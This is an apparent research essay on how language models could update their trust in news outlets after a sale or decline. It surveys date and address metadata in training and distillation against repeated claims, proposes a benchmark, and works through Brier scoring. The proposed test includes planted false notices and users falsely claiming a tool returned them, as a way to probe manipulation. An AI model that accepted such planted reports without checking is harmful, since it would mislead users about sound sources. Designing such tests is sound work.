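At least one large released model has had this kind of training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes a label in front of each training text. It says the label includes content type, language, domain and source, but doesn't list a date.

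### Adding a date to the address

Putting a year beside the address would separate the newspaper's old articles from its new ones, and there is early evidence that a model can use both the address and the year. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on web pages preceded by their full addresses, which often include a date. They made up a CNN address for a story about a US president meeting the British prime minister, and changed only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. This shows that a date can change what a model predicts an outlet will report, but not that it changes how much the model trusts the outlet.

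Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, used labels even closer to those an assistant would need. They built Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, and trained it on articles from 5,000 news sites, with separate fields for the site, date, authors and headline. They took the articles from web archives made between December 2016 and March 2019. They didn't test whether Grover's predictions about a site changed after the site was sold.

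Adding dates to training text helps even without addresses. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put a line such as "year: 2014" in front of sentences from nine years of news. A model trained without the years tended to mix facts from different periods. For 2019, it named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve, while the model trained with years correctly named Jerome Powell. The questions also covered who owned various organisations, which an assistant needs to know after a sale. The overall score rose modestly, from 28.1 to 29.6 on a 100-point scale for the years covered in training, and neither model could give the new answer when a fact changed after those years.

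The dated model was also easier to update. When Dhingra and colleagues trained both models further on a mixture of 2019 articles and older ones, the undated model got worse on earlier years, while the dated one lost very little unless the new articles dominated the mixture. An assistant that learns of a newspaper's decline similarly needs to keep the old rating, because the old articles are still online.

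The closest recent experiment used places instead of dates. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their address, country and continent. They then asked each question, such as which agency publishes census figures, about two countries, and counted a success only if the model shifted towards the right answer for both. Training with labels raised the success rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for one with 3 billion. The researchers didn't use the year recorded for each article, but they suggest testing publication dates as another label.

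Mukherjee and colleagues also found that when they left a whole continent's articles out of training, the labels didn't make up for the missing text. Similarly, a date label could help a model learn from articles published after a sale only if some of them were in its training data, so it couldn't help with a sale that happened after the cutoff.

A second label may also add less than hoped. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that either a web address or a detailed quality score let a model reach the same test results with 40% less text. When they used both, the model learned faster at first but ended up about as good as one trained with neither. They measured general knowledge and didn't test dates, so an address and a date might still work well together for judging sources.

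Labels can also have drawbacks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. An assistant that had learned to rely on dates might therefore do worse on a page without one.

Another approach is to train a separate model on each period. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a system that does this and then combines only the models from periods up to the date in question. Text written after a sale could then never affect the rating of a 2018 article. For a current article, though, the simplest version gives every period equal weight, so five models trained when the newspaper was good would outweigh the one trained on its new articles. Another version learns the weights, which might reduce this problem.

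All of these methods need correct dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of old Polish texts, treats a printed date as a claim to check before using it to limit a model's training data. The rewritten articles at TUAW showed that recent web pages need checking too. Developers could do this by recording when a public web archive first captured each page.

### Retraining that keeps old preferences

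Developers can also adjust a model after its main training. Schuster and colleagues did this to stop a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from believing claims just because they were repeated. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to imitate it. Each example contained two conflicting tables from named sources, in one version with each table shown once and in another with one of them repeated. The student had to match the teacher's answer to the plain version in both cases. Training minimised

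loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 if they match.

Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 80%. The student gives it 75% on the plain version, but only 45% when the rival table appears twice. The student's divergences from the teacher are about 0.007 and 0.258, so the loss is 0.21, nearly all of it from the repetition. Training therefore pushes the student mainly to ignore the second copy.

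The researchers trained the student with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also added a prompt about credibility. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Government agency compared with | Effect of repetition | Preference for the agency without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| A table with no source | 45.9 before, 9.55 after | 29.6 before, 21.5 after |
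| A social media user | 33.2 before, 7.2 after | 3.4 before, 9.1 after |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the second, the preference for the agency nearly tripled, which may be welcome but goes beyond preserving the original preference. These figures come from a single small model and combine the effects of the retraining and the prompt.

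Keeping the original preference is a mistake when a source's reputation is out of date. The method treats the teacher's preferences as correct, which did no harm here because the sources were invented and had no history. If a teacher still trusted the Ashland Daily Tidings, the student would learn to trust it too, and to keep trusting it when other sources repeated a different account, even though some of that repetition could be real confirmation.

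Developers could fix this by changing which of the teacher's answers the student copies. For outlets that hadn't changed, and for any article from before a sale, the student would still copy the teacher's usual answer. For later articles from an outlet whose new owner had dismissed the newsroom, it would copy the answer the teacher gives when the outlet's name is removed from the question. The training examples would also have to include sales that changed nothing, or the student might learn to distrust every outlet with a new owner. No published study seems to have tried this.

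### A proposed test

No published test seems to measure whether a model's trust in an outlet adjusts when the outlet changes. The test proposed here adapts Khan and colleagues' method. The same article appears in four versions under one outlet's name, dated before or after the outlet's sale and with or without a notice of the sale. For each version, the assistant states how likely the article's main claim is to be true.

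A test with only ruined newspapers would reward an assistant for distrusting everything, so this one needs several kinds of outlet.

| Outlet | What the notice reports | Right response to articles dated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | The new owner dismissed the newsroom | Trust them less |
| Sold but unchanged | The new owner kept the editor and staff | Trust them about as much as before |
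| Recovered | A new editor arrived and recent checks found few errors | Trust them more |
| Sound, with a false notice | The newsroom has closed, which is untrue | Check, then trust them as before |
| Invented | Any of the above | Follow the evidence in the notice |

Articles from before the change should always keep their old rating. The researchers could follow *MAPLE* and count a success only if the assistant responds correctly to the articles from both periods.

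Comparing invented outlets with famous ones shows whether a model's memory keeps it from using the notices. If the model responds to a notice about an invented newspaper but ignores the same notice about a famous one, its memory of the famous name is probably the reason. If it ignores both, it isn't using the notices.

The test includes false notices because someone could discredit a rival by planting a report of its collapse. The assistant needs a fair chance to find out whether a notice is true, for instance through a search tool that returns an ownership record and the newspaper's recent bylines. Otherwise the test would only measure how suspicious the assistant is in general. In some versions, the user should only claim that a tool returned the notice, since such claims were often persuasive in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

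Two details of the wording could distort the results. If the prompt omits today's date, a model might mistake a recent sale for a future event. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses that models associate with different years to estimate which year they implicitly treat as the present. Across 13 models, the estimates were within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Models can also be inconsistent in how they handle different descriptions of time, so some notices should give the month of the sale and others how long ago it was.

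Researchers should also ask the assistant an ordinary question, with the article among its search results, and record whether it uses the article. A model's stated opinion of an outlet can differ from how it treats that outlet's articles when answering. A score based only on probabilities would miss the error when an assistant leaves out a sound newspaper without comment, because the assistant never states a probability.

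With 20 outlets of each kind and 20 articles per outlet, the four versions come to 8,000 prompts, which would be cheap to run, but checking the articles would cost much more. The researchers can make up the events for invented outlets and decide which reports are true, but someone would have to check 1,600 real articles from the other four kinds against records. For real articles, only the versions with the true date should count towards the accuracy score. The versions with a changed date show how much the date affects trust.

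### Scoring misplaced trust and misplaced distrust

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a standard way to grade stated probabilities:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an assistant still has 95% confidence in a newspaper that is now right 60% of the time. It scores 0.0025 on each true claim and 0.9025 on each false one, so its average is

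0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.36

This is worse than answering 50% every time. With 60% confidence, it would score 0.24.

Now suppose a newspaper was sold but is still right 95% of the time. An assistant that lowers its confidence to 60% because of the sale scores 0.17, and one that stays at 95% scores 0.05. Both mistakes add the same amount, about 0.12, because the expected score is

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (confidence − accuracy)²

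and confidence is off by 35 points in each case. The first part of the formula is unavoidable unless the assistant can tell a newspaper's true claims from its false ones. It also makes raw scores misleading across outlets. An assistant that wrongly distrusts a sound newspaper scores 0.17, which looks better than the 0.24 of one that judges a declined newspaper perfectly. Researchers should therefore subtract the unavoidable part before comparing outlets.

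The next table applies four policies to 100 newspapers that changed owners, all of which were right 95% of the time before the sale. It assumes that afterward 30 fell to 60% and 70 stayed at 95%.

| Policy | 30 declined | 70 unchanged | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% confidence in all | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Drop to 60% for all | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Use the average, 84.5%, for all | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
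| Tell the two groups apart | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

If the test included only the declined newspapers, an assistant that distrusted every sold newspaper would score as well as one with perfect judgment. Over all 100, that assistant scores worst. With these figures, lowering trust to 60% for every sold newspaper beats keeping it at 95% only if more than half of them decline. Mild caution about all of them does slightly better than no caution, but most of the possible improvement comes from finding out which ones changed.

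The score weights every claim equally, though a false report about contaminated water can do far more harm than a wrong football result. Researchers could report scores for high-stakes claims separately.

### Separating results by time since the cutoff

A single average would mix sales a model may remember from training with later ones it can only read about. Suppose a model scores 0.26 on declined newspapers sold long before the cutoff and 0.36 on those sold after it. If four-fifths of the test sales are old, the average is 0.28, which hides that the model isn't responding to recent sales at all.

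The groups should depend on each model's cutoff, not on fixed calendar dates. A sale in May 2026 falls before the announced cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2 and after that of GPT-6 Astra, so the same question would test memory in the first model and reading in the second. Sales from the two years before the cutoff should form a separate group, because some models' knowledge becomes sparse well before the announced date.

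Ideally, researchers would compare models that differ only in their training cutoff. Dhingra and colleagues trained a separate model on each year's news from 2010 to 2018 and found that accuracy dropped as the test year got further from the training year, more steeply for later years than for earlier ones. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions a newer family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If its training text includes German newspapers, researchers could use it to study those that came under Nazi control after 1933.

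Time since the cutoff also matters for outlets that nobody has reported on. When Dhingra and colleagues asked their model, trained on dated text, about years further in the future, its confidence in its last known answers fell, and fell faster for facts that had changed before. An assistant's trust in a newspaper should probably decline in the same way, and faster if the paper has had three owners in ten years.

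A model's confidence in most newspapers should fall only slightly after its cutoff. If 3% of sound outlets a year fell from 95% accuracy to 60%, an outlet with no news about it would have an expected accuracy of about 93% two years after the cutoff. The test should therefore include ordinary newspapers with no sale or notice of change. A model whose confidence in all of them fell to 70% after two years would underrate nearly every one.
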